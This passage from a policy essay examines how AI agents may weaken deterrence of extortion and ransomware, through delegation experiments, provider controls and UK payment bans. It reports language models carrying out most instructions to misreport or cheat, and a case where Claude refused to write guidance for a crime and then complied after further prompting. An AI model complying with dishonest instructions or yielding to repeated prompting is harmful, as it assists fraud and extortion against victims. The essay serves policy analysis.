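An agent also lets one person attack many firms. If each attack carries a separate 3 per cent chance of getting him caught, fifty attacks carry about a 78 per cent chance. However, he faces only one trial. If he finishes all the attacks before his arrest and the sentence stays the same, the average cost of punishment falls to about $3,100 per attack. The real drop would be smaller, because judges can add time for extra victims and one attack may give investigators a lead on the others.

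### Why a longer sentence is a weak answer

For someone indifferent to risk, doubling the chance of punishment deters as much as doubling the punishment. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance mattered more. In his theory, that would mean offenders like taking risks.

Later research supports the observation. Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the perceived certainty of punishment is the most important factor in what people do. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, also finds far more support for certainty than for severity, and explains this without assuming a taste for risk. An offender who gets caught faces informal consequences, such as other people's censure, as well as legal punishment. More exactly, Nagin claims that the certainty of being caught deters, whatever the legal consequence, as quoted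 in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Deterrence Is Based on Certainty of Apprehension, Not Severity of Punishment*.

Cambridge Blog's *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) suggests that the severity of a punishment may have only a nominal effect when the punishment is unlikely. This roughly describes ransomware in Britain, where most of the groups responsible operate from Russia, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). Longer maximum sentences, like those in the AI Fraud Deterrence Act before Congress, would do little to deter an operator who doesn't expect to be arrested.

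Deterrence depends on the perceived risk of punishment, so an agent could weaken it without making anyone harder to catch. An operator may wrongly believe that courts will blame the agent instead of him, or may not know that his provider keeps records of what he typed.

### Cheating through a machine

Many people would not write a blackmail letter even if they were sure of getting away with it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested whether delegating to machines weakens this kind of restraint in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants watched ten die rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported.

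The first experiment divided 597 people into four groups. One group reported die rolls themselves, and the other three left the reporting to a machine. Of those three, one group wrote a rule for each of the six numbers. Another chose one of three sets of examples to train the machine, in which the reports were always accurate, sometimes inflated, or always six. The last group set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

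| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Through a machine, with a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Through a machine, by choosing training examples | about 50% |
| Through a machine, by setting a goal | about 15% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first experiment.

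The researchers expected less honesty from people who chose examples or set a goal, because neither group had to spell out a lie, but they were surprised that honesty also fell, to 75 per cent, among those who wrote rules. Someone who tells a machine to report a six whenever the die shows a two can hardly deny what he is doing, so deniability can't explain the whole effect.

Setting a dial to "maximize profit" is much like telling an agent to make money without saying how. In the experiments, this kind of instruction weakened people's restraint the most. It would also make intent to extort the hardest for a prosecutor to prove.

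Operators usually give agents written instructions, though, and the results for those were less alarming. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a machine. They classified about a quarter of their instructions as requests for some cheating, and they requested no more of it from machines than from people. In a fourth study, participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare it for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0 per cent of the income and machines 82.9 per cent.

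The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. The four language models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, carried out about 95 per cent in the die task and 60 per cent in the tax task. People might have worded their requests to machines differently, so the researchers also gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other. The models still mostly complied, and many of the human agents still refused.

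Newer models have replaced all four, so these compliance rates may not hold today. The findings about people will probably stay valid longer, because they depend on how people feel when they give an instruction.

### Blame that moves to the delegate

People also use human delegates to avoid an unpleasant choice. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had participants share money with a stranger, either directly or through an agent they selected. The strangers received much less when agents made the decision. Participants could pick an agent who would choose a mean split, so they never had to choose one themselves.

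In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose a human or machine agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. An operator who tries several models and keeps the one that produces no objections makes a similar choice.

Delegating can also protect a person from other people's anger. In *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Bartling and Fischbacher let one player choose between a fair and an unfair division of money or leave the choice to a second player. Players who lost out could pay to punish either of the two. When the second player chose the unfair division, most of the punishment went to him rather than to the player who had delegated the choice.

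*Hiding Behind Machines*, an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, suggests that people may punish someone less for a bad result when he delegated the task to a machine than when he delegated it to another person, even though a machine can't take the punishment for him. An operator who intended the crime gets no such leniency under the law, but he may hope for it from a jury. If arrest deters people partly because others will condemn them, milder condemnation would weaken that deterrent too.

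All these experiments involve small sums and lawful choices, with no risk of arrest and no frightened victim. In the die task, honest reporting earned about 35 cents on average, and reporting only sixes earned 60, about 25 cents more. Köbis and colleagues note that the die task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling, but these are very different from threatening to publish a hospital's records.

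The experiments therefore support the claim that delegation weakens restraint, but they don't establish by how much. They also apply more to newcomers than to professional criminals. A man who has extorted twenty companies presumably feels little moral discomfort for an agent to remove. A bookkeeper in her last week at work, with access to the company's files, might never write a threat herself but might tell an agent to find out what the files are worth.

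### Accomplices who refuse and accomplices who talk

An extortionist who needs a translator, a negotiator and someone to collect the money has to ask three people. Human agents in the Köbis experiments agreed at most 40 per cent of the time. At that rate, only about 6 per cent of extortionists would recruit all three at the first attempt. Real criminals do far better because they approach people they expect to agree, but everyone they ask learns something about the plan and could warn the police.

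Accomplices remain a risk after the crime has begun. *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021) describes the Calabrian mafia's abduction of Cesare Casella in January 1988. Almost two years later, armed officers hid in a car meant to deliver a ransom and captured one of the kidnappers, Giuseppe Strangio. He agreed to cooperate and sent messages from prison to help keep the hostage alive. Casella escaped a month later.

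Italy also stopped granting prison privileges to people involved in ransom kidnappings unless they cooperated with the authorities. Such a rule gives each gang member a reason to inform and to fear that the others will. It does much less against an operator whose only helper is an AI agent. He can back out more easily than a gang member, but he probably gains more than he loses by working without people who could betray him.

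### Providers as a point of refusal

A provider can do part of what a reluctant accomplice does. It can train its model to refuse, close the operator's account and report him to the police. Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may also leave more evidence than delegating to a person.

But an operator can easily try again after a refusal. In the Chinese police case, Claude first declined to write the guidance and then complied after more prompting. Unlike a person who refuses to join an extortion and remembers being asked, a model may start a new session with no trace of the earlier request, so the refused request is useful as evidence only if the provider keeps a record of it and someone reviews that record.

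Warnings built into a model's instructions help, but they work best when they are specific. Köbis and colleagues tested three messages in two positions. A statement at the end of the user's instructions that the model was not permitted to misreport die rolls worked better than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. A provider can't write a prohibition for every crime a customer might think of. It could write one for a well-known danger such as extortion, but an agent that has only been told to make money may not treat its plan as extortion.

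Closing an account is a small penalty, because the operator can open another with a different card. In Becker's terms, it makes the crime harder to commit but doesn't change the chance of punishment. If crime is deterred mainly by the certainty of arrest, a report that lets the police identify the operator matters more than closing his account. But reporting requires providers to inspect conversations, and they will sometimes accuse people who were writing fiction or testing their employer's defences.

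A determined criminal can avoid provider controls by running an open-weight model on his own machine. But someone tempted into a first offence is more likely to use an ordinary subscription, often in his own name. Provider controls are therefore better suited to first-time offenders, whose restraint an agent is most likely to weaken, than to established gangs.

### Payments and sanctions

Gangs and lone operators still need to collect the money, whether a person or an AI agent made the plan. Financial sanctions can make some of those payments illegal. Britain has sanctioned 63 Russian-speaking ransomware criminals since 2024, according to the Cabinet Office. In the United States, McDermott Will & Emery's *Ransomware* calls the Treasury's sanctions rules the main legal hurdle to paying a ransom.

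These rules depend on knowing who will receive the money. A victim who has exchanged messages only with an agent may not know whether its operator is on a sanctions list. Enforcement has also been slow. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that British authorities opened their first investigation into a suspected breach of cyber sanctions only this year.

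A ban on paying ransoms can be enforced without identifying the criminal, because it applies to the victim. On 3 December 2026 the British government confirmed that it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and councils, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (Zorz, 2026) cites a BBC report that the ban will also cover threats to publish stolen data and that organisations that pay will face sanctions, including fines. The ban is not yet law. The government intends to include it in the National Security Bill and to publish further measures in a National Cyber Action Plan later in December.

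Medium and large businesses will still be allowed to pay, unless sanctions law forbids it, but must report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days. An earlier proposal would have required victims not covered by the ban to tell officials before paying, so that the government could block illegal payments. Martin notes that neither the announcement nor the minister's statement to Parliament mentioned that proposal.

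The reporting rule could supply some of the missing information about who pays and how much. But reporting will be voluntary for small businesses, the victims that cheap agents are most likely to add. The dentist who received a £4,200 demand would probably fall outside both the ban and the duty to report.

### Whether a ban would change whom an agent attacks

The government argues that criminals will stop attacking organisations that can't pay. Some of the 38 participants at a workshop held by the London think tank RUSI in early 2025 doubted this, Zorz reports, because most attackers are opportunistic and don't single out British victims. Britain probably accounts for less than a tenth of ransomware victims worldwide, so the gangs would lose only a small part of their income even if everyone complied. The government will also keep its list of critical infrastructure secret, so an attacker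 may not know that a victim is barred from paying.

Cheap agents strengthen these doubts. Suppose a ban on ransom payments reduces the chance of payment from one in four to one in fifty. A gang that spends $20,000 on each attack then needs ransoms above $1 million to make a profit, and will probably look elsewhere. An operator who spends $500 breaks even at $25,000. He may not bother to exclude hospitals from his agent's search, and the attacks would harm them even if they never paid.

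On the other hand, an agent can sort victims as easily as it finds them. Schools and councils are easy to recognise, so an operator who believes the ban works can tell his agent to skip them. The agent might then target private firms instead. That would protect public services but shift the harm to businesses, unless the agent would have targeted those businesses anyway.

American states have tried narrower bans. North Carolina and Florida stopped state and local bodies from paying ransoms, and by July 2024 Tennessee also had restrictions, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024). North Carolina also forbids public bodies to communicate with the attackers. *Ohio law to require local governments to formally approve ransomware payments* (2025) explains a milder rule that Ohio chose in 2025, which lets a local government pay only if its legislative authority formally approves.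 A vote takes time and is public, which makes it harder for an attacker to force a quick, quiet payment.

The Biden administration considered a wider ban on ransomware payments but dropped the idea. Anne Neuberger, then a deputy national security adviser, said in PubKGroup's *Why White House Won’t Ban Ransomware Payments* that companies were too poorly prepared to recover without paying, so a ban would drive payments underground. The police would then lose information they need to catch attackers, and punishment would become less certain.

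Fining victims who pay ransoms, without banning payment, may achieve little. If a firm would pay $100,000 to recover its files and expects a $20,000 fine, the extortionist can still collect just under $80,000. In an experiment reported in *Coping with Digital Extortion*, attackers lowered their ransoms in response to measures meant to discourage payment, which made those measures less effective. *“Extortionality” in Ransomware Attacks* uses a mathematical model in which each payment encourages attacks on other firms. Taxes or subsidies can correct this if attackers don't adapt, but if they do, a ban may be the only remedy. An AI agent that sets a price for each victim could adapt quickly, which makes the case for a ban somewhat stronger than it was when gangs charged everyone the same.

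It will be hard to tell whether the British ban has worked, because ransomware payments can drop by a third in a year without any national ban. According to Nawrocki (2025), in *Ransomware Payments Dwindle as Governments Fight Back*, payments reported to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit fell from $1.1 billion in 2023 to $734 million in 2024, while the number of reported attacks barely changed.

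Italy's experience with kidnapping shows that a law can easily get credit for a decline that began before it. In March 1991, parliament passed a law to freeze the assets of hostages and their close families to prevent ransom payments. But kidnappings averaged 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 and only about ten a year over the following decade. Barbieri and Mete consider the law a weak explanation for the end of the kidnappings. They give more weight to political pressure and tougher policing, and think it highly likely that ransom payments continued after 1991.

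Vannini, Detotto and Mccannon (2019), in *Ransom Kidnapping*, are more favourable to such limits because they find that the limits reduce the number of kidnappings. But they warn that people who are still kidnapped may be held for longer or killed. A data extortionist might similarly respond to a ban by publishing one hospital's records to frighten the next victim.

Harsher sentences can also make the remaining crimes worse. Detotto, Mccannon and Vannini (2015), in *Evidence of Marginal Deterrence*, found that deaths became more common when Italy raised the penalty for kidnapping, because kidnappers then had less extra punishment to fear for murder. Legislators who want to deter extortionists from publishing patients' records therefore need to make the sentence for publication clearly heavier than the sentence for threatening it. When an AI agent carries out the extortion, that difference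 can influence only the operator. If he lets the agent decide what to do when the deadline passes, the heavier sentence can deter publication only if he considered it when he wrote the instructions.
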